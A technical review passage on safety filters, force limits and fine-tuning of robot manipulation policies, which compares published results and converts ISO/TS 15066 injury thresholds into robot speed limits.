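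The assumptions behind the AEGIS safety proof did not always hold in these tests. The vision-language model sometimes named the wrong object, the detector misplaced it, or the software discarded points that belonged to it. Other parts of the arm could also hit the obstacle. Agarwal added ellipsoids along the wrist and forearm, which reduced collisions from 31.3% to 25.2%. When the simulator supplied the obstacle's exact shape and position, the same change reduced them from 21.9% to 14.4%, so some collisions remained even without vision errors. The elbow and upper arm were still unprotected, and the filter only approximately predicted how the links would move. If no velocity satisfied all the conditions, Agarwal's filter executed the policy's original action.

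Hu and colleagues also used AEGIS on a real Franka arm. The unfiltered policy hit the obstacles and the filtered one avoided them, but the paper presents these results in a video and gives no collision rates.

### Finding the target from the policy's attention

A filter must let the robot's hand touch the object it is meant to pick up while keeping the hand away from everything else. Identifying the objects with a vision-language model takes too long to repeat at every control step. It took 1.1 seconds on Agarwal's hardware, where a step lasts 0.05 seconds. AEGIS therefore identifies the obstacle once, at the start, and does not track it if it moves.

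In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) get the target from π0.5 itself. Transformer networks have many parallel units called heads, which compute attention weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to a calculation. In four trial runs, the researchers looked for heads that gave the most weight to the part of the image showing the object the arm was reaching for, or the place where it would put the object down. They used the best one in all their main experiments.

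The KNOWS filter scores each object by adding up its attention weights over recent steps and dividing the total by the object's area in the image, so that large objects do not score higher just because of their size. If one object scores clearly higher than the rest, the filter treats it as the target and every other movable object as an obstacle. Otherwise, it treats all movable objects as obstacles. A segmentation network updates the objects' positions at every step. If no permitted action exists, the robot stops. Reading the attention weights takes 0.8 milliseconds, and the whole filter takes 49 milliseconds, just within the 50 available.

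Park and colleagues added obstacles that move for 1.5 seconds during the attempt. They compared KNOWS with a filter that received the obstacle's exact position only at the start. The table averages the published results over four groups of tasks.

| | No filter | Position fixed at start | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a collision | 76.3% | 70.8% | 26.9% |
| Task success | 69.4% | 63.5% | 69.1% |
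| Success without a collision | 21.4% | 25.5% | 55.8% |

An outdated position gave almost no protection. When the obstacles stayed still, however, KNOWS collided more often than the fixed filter (27.4% compared with 20.8%), though the fixed filter had the advantage of exact positions from the simulator. KNOWS did worst on long tasks with an obstacle in the arm's path, where it collided in 39.5% of attempts and succeeded in 35.0%. The fixed filter collided in 14.0% of attempts on those tasks and succeeded in 48.0%. Like AEGIS, KNOWS protects only the hand, and Park and colleagues describe its barrier condition as a practical safety margin, not a formal guarantee.

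The attention signal may also be less reliable when the policy is performing poorly. In an analysis of 80 attempts at long tasks, the early signal on the correct object was stronger in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time. Unlike AEGIS, KNOWS depends on the policy's attention, which fine-tuning can change. A KL bound on the policy's actions does not limit that change, so a developer would need to check the chosen attention head again after fine-tuning.

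Agarwal's filter follows a moving obstacle by identifying it once and then tracking the movement of its pixels between camera images, without using the policy's attention. Across six simulated conditions, five with moving obstacles, it reduced the collision rate from 65.6% to 27.3%, compared with 35.7% for AEGIS. Task success was 61.4%, close to the 62.9% without a filter. In a small test on a real arm, a person carried the obstacle across the arm's path. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task 11 times with the filter and 13 times without.

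### Filtering during training

A filter that runs on the finished robot needs accurate positions, which are hard to obtain on a walking humanoid with noisy sensors. Yang and colleagues designed CBF-RL to teach the policy to avoid obstacles without one. In simulation, a filter corrects each unsafe action before the robot executes it, and the reward includes the term

$$\min(\dot{h} + \alpha h,\ 0) + \exp\left(-\frac{\|v_{\text{policy}} - v_{\text{safe}}\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1.$$

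The first part penalises a proposed velocity that breaks the barrier condition, and the rest penalises the size of the filter's correction. In the earlier example, the gripper is 10 centimetres from a wall and the filter permits at most 0.2 metres per second. If the policy proposes 0.5 metres per second, the gripper moves at 0.2, but the policy receives a penalty of 0.3 from the first part and, with $\sigma = 0.5$, another 0.3 from the rest. A proposal of 0.2 metres per second or less receives no penalty.

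Yang and colleagues tested each component on a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table gives success rates in 1,000 random layouts.

| Used during training | With a filter afterwards | Without a filter afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Barrier reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

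Once the filter was removed, the policy trained with only a filter did worse than a policy that had never had one. The filter had corrected the policy's unsafe actions during training, but nothing in the reward discouraged the policy from proposing them. Developers who train with a filter and then remove it could therefore end up with a more dangerous robot than if they had trained without a filter.

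The barrier reward accounts for most of the policy's success without a filter. Adding a filter during training raised that success rate by only 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance. The difference was larger under random disturbances to the robot's motion, where the combined method succeeded 91.7% of the time and the reward alone 87.6%. The filter also prevented violations during training. Removing it after combined training still raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, so the policy had learned to avoid most dangers but not all.

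Yang and colleagues then trained walking policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran them on the real robot without a filter. The robot located obstacles with a depth camera and changed its velocity to avoid them, even when it received a command to walk into one. It also climbed stairs without seeing them, using only measurements from its own body. The CBF-RL policy climbed up and down steps 30 centimetres high, while a policy trained without CBF-RL caught its feet and stumbled. The stair training also changed the reward for lifting the feet and penalised force on the swinging foot, so the barrier may not explain the whole difference. The published tests are individual runs and do not include a failure rate.

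The CBF-RL experiments used PPO and did not include later fine-tuning. Without a filter, the policy's learned avoidance behavior has no barrier guarantee, and further training on task reward alone could weaken that behavior.

### Detours and dead ends

Agarwal's results give some support to many engineers' worry that a filter will make a robot overcautious or leave it stuck. On SafeLIBERO, the share of attempts that avoided a collision but failed the task rose from 1.5% without a filter to 21.9% when the filter protected the hand, wrist and forearm. The share that succeeded without a collision also rose, from 15.1% to 52.9%. Most of the unfiltered attempts included a collision, so many of the new collision-free failures probably replaced attempts with collisions rather than safe successes.

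In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) found a much larger drop in task success. A real arm sorted blocks while a person reached into the same area. It completed the task in 43% of 30 attempts with a barrier-function filter, compared with 77% without one. The filter often pushed the arm away from the person and into positions that the demonstrations did not cover, and the policy could not recover.

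Their alternative, PACS, slows or stops the arm along the path the policy has already chosen. It calculates a smooth path through the actions in a chunk and repeatedly checks that the arm could still stop in time along that path. The policy receives images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing the arm does not give it unfamiliar inputs. PACS completed the sorting task in 80% of attempts with no safety violations. In three simulated tasks with a moving object, it averaged 69%, compared with 4% for the barrier filter and 70% for the same controller without safety interventions.

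These results are consistent with those of AEGIS. On SafeLIBERO, hitting an obstacle often ruined the task, so going around it could raise success. In the sorting task, the unfiltered policy usually succeeded despite being in an unsafe state 67% of the time, so a detour could do little to raise success. Braking is a good response to a person who will soon move away, but an arm that can only brake will wait indefinitely if a milk carton blocks its path. Römer and colleagues leave stationary obstacles to future work.

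A filter can avoid some late, disruptive corrections by looking further ahead. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) corrects the whole chunk of actions while the policy is still generating it. The policy, π0.5, refines a chunk of ten actions in ten rounds. After each round, the filter predicts the hand's path, makes the smallest change that keeps it clear of the obstacles, and returns the result to the policy for further refinement. On SafeLIBERO, 82.8% of attempts were free of collisions and 81.6% succeeded, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS. However, this filter received the obstacles' positions from the simulator and AEGIS had to find them in images, so better information may explain part of the improvement.

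A filter that looks one chunk ahead can still allow an action that breaks no limit but leaves the policy with no chance of finishing the task safely. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) calls this a safe dead end. In one simulated search for an apple, the unfiltered policy failed with a safety cost of 23. A method that considered only the safety of the next actions ended the attempt early with a cost of 3. The paper's method, which also estimates whether the policy can still finish, reached the apple with a cost of 11. Reaching the apple may justify the extra cost of 8 if it represents harmless bumps, but not if it includes an injury.

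### Limiting force

A distance-based filter cannot control contact that the task requires. KNOWS stops treating an object as an obstacle once it becomes the target, so the hand may press on it with any force. Its filter tracks only movable objects, so it would not have stopped the ring-tracing probe from pushing into the table with 8,452.5 newtons. Agarwal explicitly leaves out tasks that require contact with the hazard.

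In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) tested a filter that predicts force. Before each decision, the filter runs the proposed chunk in an exact copy of the simulator's state and checks for forces above 200 newtons, disturbed objects, excessive tilt and collisions of the arm with itself. If the chunk is unsafe, the filter tries 15 others from the same policy. If those are also unsafe, it adds lifting the hand as an option. On one group of long tasks, the share of π0.5's attempts without a violation rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, while success fell from 88.0% to 83.0%. These figures combine all the limits, so they do not isolate the effect on force.

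No real robot has an exact copy of its surroundings, and on another group of tasks, typical position errors of about 3 millimetres removed 70% of the safety gain. The calculation also took 5 to 8 seconds whenever the first choice was unsafe, while each decision covers only a quarter of a second of motion. Bolla tried replacing the simulator with learned critics. The critics recognised dangerous situations well, but when they compared a safe and an unsafe action in the same situation, they scored the safe one higher only 55% to 56% of the time.

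Cao and colleagues' filter uses a force sensor and does not need to predict the surroundings. In PaCo-VLA, a VLA proposes the target, the stage of the task and how stiff the arm should be. Software running 250 times a second limits those settings, slows the arm when the sideways force passes 15 newtons and stops it at 25. The high rate matters on hard surfaces. If the earlier probe moved into the stiffer surface at 10 millimetres per second, the force would rise by 20 newtons between checks at this rate, but by 250 newtons at AEGIS's 20 checks per second.

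The safety checks were also applied to policies that command motion directly. In simulated contact tasks, the share of π0.5's attempts that stayed within the force, torque and energy limits rose from 87.5% to 95.8%, while its success rate stayed at 26.4%. For OpenVLA, another VLA, the share rose from 73.1% to 82.7%. The mathematical guarantee covers energy but not peak force. In one set of 192 simulated trials, PaCo-VLA never broke the energy condition but exceeded a force or torque limit in 4.7% of attempts.

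On a real arm, PaCo-VLA inserted a connector in 27 of 30 attempts, compared with 18 and 11 for two other controllers. None of the 90 attempts exceeded the force thresholds. All three controllers used the same thresholds, so this test does not show how many excessive forces the filter prevented.

PACS can limit the energy of an impact with a person. In a task where the arm took blocks from a person's hand, Römer and colleagues allowed up to 0.265 joules for a free hand and 0.014 joules for a trapped one. If the moving parts behave like a 3-kilogram mass, those limits correspond to speeds of about 0.42 and 0.10 metres per second. One imitation-trained policy succeeded in 97% of attempts and another in 80%, both without exceeding the limits. But an arm pressing without moving has no kinetic energy, so a limit on impact energy alone does not prevent it from pressing too hard.

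## Fine-tuning experiments on physical robots

Safety costs and filters prevented many collisions in simulation, but a physical robot can damage itself or its surroundings while it is learning. In several recent experiments, researchers greatly improved a pretrained policy within minutes or hours of practice on a real robot. These experiments provide much less evidence about safety, because most of the researchers measured success but not collisions or contact forces. None of them enforced a KL bound relative to the base policy. They limited changes to the policy in other ways, and relied on force caps, recovery policies and human operators to prevent damage.

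### What changes on hardware

Every attempt on a real robot takes time and wears out the machine. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) trained for 400 to 1,000 attempts per task in *RL Token*, which produced 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data. In simulation, Lu and colleagues collected 4,000 attempts in every round of training.

Small numbers of attempts also limit what a safety test can show. Lu and colleagues tested each fine-tuned policy 40 times per task on a real arm. Even if none of the 40 attempts had included a collision, the true rate could have been as high as 7% at 95% confidence.

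Delay also matters more on hardware, because small errors have immediate physical effects. In *VLA-Precision*, Su, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how often a VLA needs new camera images during delicate insertion tasks. π0.5 succeeded 58.3% of the time when it executed three actions between images, but only 6.7% of the time when it executed six, or about 0.4 seconds of motion. Each action was a movement relative to the previous position, so errors added up until the next image.

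If an operator triggers an emergency stop just before the arm hits the table, the event isn't counted as a collision, although the policy would have caused one. A useful safety record therefore needs the number of emergency stops as well as the number of collisions.

### Table contact during bead placement

Lu and colleagues describe in unusual detail a training run that went wrong on a real arm. The robot had to arrange 16 coloured beads into the four blocks of the Microsoft logo. Training changed only the noise fed to the frozen π0.5, within the limit of −5 to 5 per coordinate mentioned earlier. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trained the noise policy to choose noise that two critics rated highly.

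The robot made 32 attempts during this run, and its arm unintentionally touched the table at some point. By the end of the recorded training, the largest noise output in a batch had reached 4.96, almost at the limit. Most coordinates were much smaller. Their average absolute value rose from 0.60 to 1.04, compared with 0.80 for draws from a standard Gaussian.

The critics' ratings suggest that prediction errors pushed the policy in this direction. Over the last 200 updates, the two critics' ratings differed by 0.916 on average for noise the policy proposed, but by only 0.151 for noise the robot had already tried. Ratings were also 4.43 higher for the proposed noise. If this run used the same reward and critic training as the simulated ones, a true difference could not exceed 1, so most of the predicted advantage was false.

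This run tested a limit on the amplitude of the noise, not a KL bound. In the state that produced the output of 4.96, half of the policy's random draws for that coordinate would have been at least that large. A standard Gaussian reaches that value about 3.5 times in 10 million draws. The data-processing inequality therefore implies that the KL divergence of the policy's noise distribution from the original was at least 6.7 nats in that state.

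A KL limit of 0.5 nats in every state would therefore have ruled out this change, but it might not have prevented the table contact. Lu and colleagues do not report which noise preceded the contact or how hard the arm hit the table, so the link between extreme noise and the accident is plausible but unproven.

### Learning from successful attempts

Lu and colleagues used advantage-weighted regression (AWR) instead of SAC for their main comparison on real robots. AWR makes the noise from successful attempts more probable, with extra weight on choices that turned out better than expected. Unlike SAC, it does not search for untried noise that a critic rates highly. In a second version, people also supplied corrective demonstrations, which the software converted into the noise that would have produced them.

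| Task | Base policy | AWR | AWR with human corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup stacking | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Toy fishing | 55% | 80% | 90% |
| Sequential insertion | 15% | 70% | 90% |
| Bead placement | 5% | 35% | 55% |
| Average | 37.5% | 71.3% | 83.8% |

Lu and colleagues describe AWR as the safer choice for real robots. That is plausible, since it learns from actions the robot has already executed in successful attempts. But their comparison reports only success rates and training time, not collisions, emergency stops or force measurements, and it omits SAC. The results therefore do not show how much safer AWR was, or whether its policies were safer than the base policy.

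Counting collisions is feasible even in small experiments. *VLA-Stem* (2026) reports collision rates for a real UR7e arm over 15 attempts per task and condition. A safety policy trained only in simulation reduced these rates from 73–100% to 20–40%.

Learning from successful attempts also gives limited protection. If the gripper scraped the table on its way to a successful placement, AWR would treat that attempt as a good example. Fitting a Gaussian to the noise values from successful attempts can make untried values likely. For example, if those attempts took two separate routes past an obstacle, the Gaussian would peak between them.

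### Low-rank updates and a recovery policy

Walking robots can damage themselves by falling while they learn. Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, tried to prevent this when fine-tuning trotting and jumping policies for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. They froze the pretrained policy and added a small trainable component to each layer of the network. If $W_0$ is the layer's frozen weight matrix and $x$ its input, the output before the activation function is

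$$h = W_0x + BAx,$$

apart from a constant scaling factor on the second term. Only $A$ and $B$ change during training. In the main experiments their product has rank 1, so the adjustment can move a layer's output along only one direction. This reduces the number of trainable parameters by about 99%. Training begins with $B = 0$, so the first policy is identical to the pretrained one.

The rank restricts the direction of the adjustment but not its size. Multiplying $B$ by ten makes the adjustment ten times larger and leaves the rank at 1. Restricting the update to low rank therefore does not bound the KL divergence.

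The second safeguard is a separate recovery policy that returns the robot to a stable standing position. It takes control when software monitoring the robot's state predicts a violation, such as excessive tilt. Daneshmand and colleagues trained this policy in simulation with varied masses, friction and external pushes. The table shows the average number of failures, such as falls and crashes, during each training run.

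| Method | Trot | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning without the safety mechanism | 14.25 | 69 |
| Full fine-tuning with the safety mechanism | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| SLowRL | 0 | 2 |

The paper does not state whether these failures happened in simulation or on the robot. They almost certainly happened in simulation, because the paper mentions the failure counts when it discusses tests of policies moved from one physics simulator to another. The hardware experiment covers only jumping and has no run without the safety mechanism, so it could not have produced the whole table.

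The paper's text also disagrees with its table. For jumping with full fine-tuning and the safety mechanism, the text gives 27 failures, while the table gives 17.5. Where the table has 69, the text has an unfilled placeholder, "x". The text reports no failures in any SLowRL run, but the table lists an average of 2 for jumping, and a later passage gives the failure count as under 20. The three methods rank in the same order in both the text and the table, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

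According to the table, the safety mechanism prevented about half of the failures in trotting and three-quarters in jumping. Adding low-rank updates reduced the failures further. All the methods used PPO with the same settings apart from the learning rate, so a narrower clipping range does not explain the difference. Daneshmand and colleagues did not test low-rank updates without the safety mechanism, so the results do not show what the updates would achieve alone.

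On the real robot, an hour of SLowRL training raised the average reward for jumping from −19 to −7. Full fine-tuning with the same safety mechanism levelled off near −15. Daneshmand and colleagues report no failure counts for this experiment, so the results support their claim about faster learning but not their claim about fewer falls.

The recovery policy also depends on a hand-designed safe region. Daneshmand and colleagues found that a region learned in simulation did not match the real robot well. A tilt threshold that works for trotting could trigger recovery too late for jumping, because a robot that has already left the ground may be tilted too far for any policy to save it.

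### Predicting failures before they happen

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, did measure failures on a physical robot. They count a failure when a person would have to step in and repair the situation, for example because a fragile object hit a wall or a ball rolled out of reach. Their method, FARL, uses a world model to predict what the policy will do over the next $H$ steps. It then calculates the risk

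$$C_H = \sum_{i=t}^{t+H} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,i-t}\Pr(\text{failure at step } i),$$

where $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ makes later failures count for less. If the risk exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy chooses the action instead. The world model and the recovery policy stay fixed while the task policy learns.

FARL needs examples of failure before training starts. For each task, people spent 30 to 60 minutes guiding the arm through 40 to 80 demonstrations each of the task itself, recoveries from dangerous positions, and failures. Deliberate failures are acceptable when the "fragile" object is a stand-in, but they would be expensive with real glassware and unacceptable with people.

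Li and colleagues tested FARL on a Franka arm with three tasks:

- pushing an object around a wall
- pushing an object while a person moved an obstacle
- kicking a ball across uneven turf

Over 50 training attempts per task, FARL had 73.1% fewer failures on average than the same training method without failure prediction and recovery. Both versions used PPO's clipping, so the improvement did not come from adding a limit on policy updates.

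The hardware figures count steps in which a failure occurred, not failed attempts. An object that rested against the wall for ten steps could count ten times, while a hard but brief impact would count once. The reduction in the share of failed attempts could therefore be larger or smaller than 73.1%. In simulation, Li and colleagues counted failed attempts, and the average reduction was 43.6%. FARL still had between 879 and 3,393 failed attempts per simulated task over a million training steps.

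The quality of both the prediction and the recovery mattered. In a simulated ball-kicking task, replacing the world model with a simpler critic led to 92% more failed attempts. Keeping the world model but replacing the recovery policy with a planner led to 130% more. The recovery policy had learned from demonstrations of escapes that the planner often failed to find.

Fine-tuning raised FARL's return on the real robot by a reported 11.3%. The same calculation gives 15.0% for the version without failure prevention, although that version started from lower scores and FARL finished higher on two of the three tasks. The scores also varied widely, so the experiment does not establish whether preventing failures helped or slowed learning.

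Li and colleagues give a proof that replacing risky actions with recovery actions improves learning, assuming that safe actions also do more for the task, on average, than risky ones. That assumption is reasonable if a failure ends the attempt, but a quick path past a vase may earn more reward than a careful one if the arm usually avoids the vase. In that case, preventing failures lowers the reward, though it may still be worthwhile.

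The FARL experiments also tested three constrained methods, including CPO, on the same pretrained policies in simulation. FARL's average returns ranged from 1,227 to 4,594, while none of the constrained methods exceeded 693 on any task. These low returns contrast with the success of SafeVLA's adaptive multiplier. The comparison covers only returns, so the constrained methods may have had fewer failures because they did less.

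### Capping force below the policy

Fine-tuning can produce new kinds of contact even when training discourages large changes to the robot's actions. Xu and colleagues froze the VLA π0.6 and trained a small network to adjust its actions, with a penalty on the squared distance from the VLA's proposals. When an Ethernet plug did not go in at first, the fine-tuned policy pressed on it and wiggled it until it did. None of the human demonstrations contained this behaviour. It made insertion faster but could break a more delicate connector, and the paper includes no force measurements.

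A compliant controller can limit the damage from such surprises without having to recognise them. The policy supplies a target position, and the controller pulls the hand towards it like a spring. Su and colleagues used controllers of this kind while fine-tuning π0.5 for chemistry tasks such as moving glass cuvettes and inserting rubber stoppers. On one type of arm, the commanded force was

$$f = K_p\,\mathrm{clip}(x_{\text{target}} - x) - K_v\,\mathrm{clip}(v),$$

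where $x$ is the hand's position, $v$ its velocity, $K_p$ the stiffness of the spring and $K_v$ the strength of the damping. Each clip keeps its input within a fixed range. The policy could also move the target only a limited distance at each step.

For example, suppose a policy explores with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres. A KL bound of 0.5 nats then allows fine-tuning to move its target by 10 millimetres, possibly that far inside a surface. If the surface pushes back with 50 newtons per millimetre, as in the earlier probe example, a rigid controller that reached the target would press with 500 newtons. A controller with a stiffness of 2 newtons per millimetre would settle at about 19 newtons. If it also clipped the position error at 5 millimetres, the force would settle at 10 newtons and would not rise if the policy aimed deeper.

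The clipping is necessary because even a soft spring can push hard when the target is far away. Without it, a target 100 millimetres below the surface would produce about 190 newtons. Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *SHaRe-RL*, make this point and cap the force directly. Their robot learned to insert industrial connectors with a clearance of 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres, using a small policy instead of a VLA. The policy chose actions 10 times a second, while the controller below it ran 500 times a second. The force limit in each direction was

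$$F_{\text{limit}} = F_{\max}\left[\alpha_{\min} + (1-\alpha_{\min})\,e^{-|F|/\theta}\right],$$

where $F$ is the measured contact force, $\alpha_{\min}$ is the smallest fraction to which the limit can shrink, and $\theta$ sets how quickly it shrinks. The limit was 30 newtons in free space and settled at 5 newtons in contact. This let the arm move quickly through the air but press only gently.

With $\alpha_{\min} = 0.15$ and $\theta = 1.27$, the limit drops to 4.5 newtons when contact starts at the full 30, then goes to 5.2 and 4.9 before settling at 5. The calculation assumes rigid contact in which the measured force always equals the previous command. It leaves out the momentum of the moving arm, which can make the first impact harder than any force the controller commanded.

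*A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation* (2022) directly measured the benefit of a compliant controller. When an unfamiliar object caused a wiping policy to turn the wrong way and hit a force gauge, the contact force with the compliant controller was about a third of that with the baseline. *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations* (2023) combined a cap on the hand's force with a torque that pushed each joint away from its limit. The torque addresses joint-limit violations, which a force cap at the hand would miss.

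Like safety filters, these controllers work regardless of the policy's KL divergence. However, a force cap low enough to protect glass may be too low for a stiff connector, so engineers have to choose it for the task. A few newtons are also enough to tip over a bottle or spill a chemical. Su and colleagues' fine-tuned policies succeeded in 177 of 180 attempts (98.3%), compared with 67.8% for π0.5 trained only on demonstrations. Su and colleagues did not report broken glass, spills or peak forces, so the effect of their safeguards on damage is unknown.

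### Human takeover

In several of these experiments, an operator could also take control of the robot during training. Stranghöner and colleagues had the operator hold down a button and steer with a handheld controller. Xu and colleagues allowed takeovers to speed up learning of behaviour that involved contact or safety risks.

Operators and force caps protect against different errors. Operators can foresee problems that no force sensor would detect, such as an arm about to knock over an open bottle, but they react slowly. If a probe moves into the surface described earlier at 10 millimetres per second and the operator takes a quarter of a second to react, the force rises by 125 newtons in that time. A controller that runs 500 times a second can respond after an increase of only 1 newton.

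Takeovers also change what the policy learns. Xu and colleagues replaced the VLA's proposal in the stored data with the human action, so the distance penalty pulled the policy towards the correction. Su and colleagues trained the policy to imitate corrections and the critics to rank them above the rejected proposals. In five of their tasks, the operator corrected an average of 2,517 steps per task, or less than three minutes of robot motion. By the end of training, the operator corrected 0.024% of steps.

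A further test by Su and colleagues shows that this result depended heavily on the training objective. Their method normally rewards actions for being better than the frozen policy's, but stops rewarding further gains once the advantage is large enough. When they changed it to maximise the critics' ratings directly, corrected steps across four tasks rose from 10,080 to 28,806, and final success without help fell from 96.25% to 8.75%. They describe no change to the penalty for moving away from the frozen policy, so that penalty apparently did not prevent the decline.

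Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, turn human corrections into a constraint on the policy. A network predicts how a person would correct the VLA's proposed action and how much such corrections vary in each dimension. The constraint is

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{(a_j-\hat a_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2} \le \varepsilon,$$

where $a$ is the policy's action, $\hat a$ the predicted correction, $\sigma_j$ its standard deviation in dimension $j$ and $D$ the number of dimensions. If people's corrections vary by 0.5 millimetres sideways and 5 millimetres in height, a sideways error of 1 millimetre counts 100 times as much as a vertical one.

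Up to a constant factor, the left-hand side is the KL divergence between two Gaussians of equal width. The constraint therefore works like a trust region centred on the predicted human correction instead of the base policy. This could help when the base policy is unsafe, because the fine-tuned policy no longer has to stay close to a dangerous action. But the constraint is enforced through a learned multiplier during training, so the policy can still violate it. The prediction may also be wrong in situations that no operator has corrected.

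Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with Xu and colleagues' method on three real tasks, using the same amount of data for both.

| Task | Success: base policy | Success: RL Token method | Success: BEE | Intervention rate: RL Token method | Intervention rate: BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone charging | 90.0% | 58.3% | 100% | 22.5% | 12.2% |
| Snack hanging | 0% | 21.7% | 85.0% | 62.1% | 17.0% |
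| Cloth aligning | 36.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.3% | 65.3% |

On the phone-charging task, the RL Token method made the policy worse than the starting policy, despite the penalty for moving away from the VLA's actions. The method needed about three times as much data to reach 96.7%.

A lower intervention rate does not necessarily mean a robot is safer. An operator may take over because the arm is about to break something, or only because it is slow to find a socket, and the published rates combine both. A very cautious operator would also produce a high rate with few accidents. In the cloth task, even BEE had an intervention rate of 65.3%, so the training record provides little evidence of what the robot would have done without an operator.

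## Injury limits and accident reports from deployed robots

A force cap or speed limit protects people only if engineers set it at the right value. For industrial robots, the values come from pain experiments and older injury research, and engineers can convert them into a speed limit for a learned policy with a short calculation. Accident reports could show whether such limits are adequate, but they rarely contain enough information to link an injury to reinforcement learning fine-tuning.

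### Pain thresholds and injury data

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, sets force and pressure limits for each region of the body. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists the values that the specification adopted. There are separate limits for sustained contact, when a robot traps or presses on part of the body, and for impacts lasting less than half a second.

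| Body region | Sustained force | Brief force | Sustained peak pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | No higher limit | 110–130 N/cm² |
| Face | 65 N | No higher limit | 110 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 140 N/cm² |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 N | 320 N | 180–190 N/cm² |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N | 220–250 N/cm² |

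Below the head, the pressure limits for brief contact are also twice those for sustained contact. A robot has to meet both the force limit and the pressure limit, because a sharp edge can cause pain with little force, while a padded surface can overload deeper tissue or knock someone over at low pressure.

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study described in *Pressure pain thresholds*. Researchers pressed a plunger against 29 body sites on 100 healthy adults while a film recorded the peak pressures. Each limit is the third quartile of the pressures at which pain began, so about three-quarters of the participants felt pain at or below it. A robot that meets the limit can therefore still hurt people.

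According to DGUV, the force limits come instead from a review of 180 publications and correspond to injuries milder than the lowest grade on a standard medical scale. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, attribute the force limits to the Mainz study as well, but DGUV commissioned that study and is the better authority.

Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, call most of the ISO limits preliminary because they rest on unverified literature data. They tested 112 people with a slow squeezing device and a striking pendulum, increasing the load until it became slightly painful. The *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022) from IFA, DGUV's research institute, draws on this work. Its worked example gives limits of 250 newtons and 205 N/cm² for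 an impact on the back of the hand. The force limit is close to ISO's 280 newtons, but the pressure limit is only about half of ISO's 380 to 400 N/cm². The comparison is rough because IFA smooths the pressure peaks.

Other experiments also produced results that differ from the ISO values. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, pain began below the ISO limits but became unbearable only above them. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* tested 37 people and found that results varied considerably between studies with different contact conditions. The ISO limits are a defensible starting point, but they do not sharply separate safe from harmful contact.

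### From a force limit to a speed limit

ISO/TS 15066 models a collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass, $m_R$, represents the robot and the other, $m_H$, the part of the body it hits. The spring represents the person's tissue and has stiffness $k$. At the moment of greatest compression, the two masses move together, and the spring has absorbed the energy of their relative motion:

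$$\frac{1}{2}\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}.$$

Solving for the speed at which the force reaches its limit gives

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k\mu}}.$$

For the hand, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. The robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus its load. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, put the moving parts of a UR10e arm at about 30 kilograms, so the unloaded arm counts as 15. The combined mass $\mu$ is then 0.577 kilograms, and the brief limit of 280 newtons gives

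$$v_{\max} = \frac{280}{\sqrt{75{,}000 \times 0.577}} \approx 1.35 \text{ metres per second}.$$

This speed is safe only if the hand can move away. A hand against a table cannot recoil, and $\mu$ becomes the robot's full 15 kilograms. For this case, Svarny and colleagues calculated a maximum speed of 0.26 metres per second under the brief limit and 0.13 under the sustained limit of 140 newtons. Zanella and colleagues recommend assuming that a body part is trapped if it might be unable to recoil.

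A small contact area lowers the allowed speed further. The back of the non-dominant hand has a sustained pressure limit of 190 N/cm². If an edge presses evenly on 0.2 square centimetres of it, the force reaches that limit at 38 newtons. The arm could then move towards a trapped hand at no more than 0.04 metres per second.

The formula can set the speed limit too low or too high. Svarny and colleagues measured 2,250 collisions and found that some robots could stay within the force limits while moving up to four times faster than the formula allowed. But Zanella and colleagues note that the simple estimate of the robot's mass is too low in some arm positions, which makes the calculated speed too high. Engineers therefore still need to measure forces on the actual machine.

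### Applying the limit to a learned policy

A safety filter can apply the result by scaling down any velocity $u$ that the policy proposes above the limit:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = u \min\left(1, \frac{v_{\max}}{\|u\|}\right).$$

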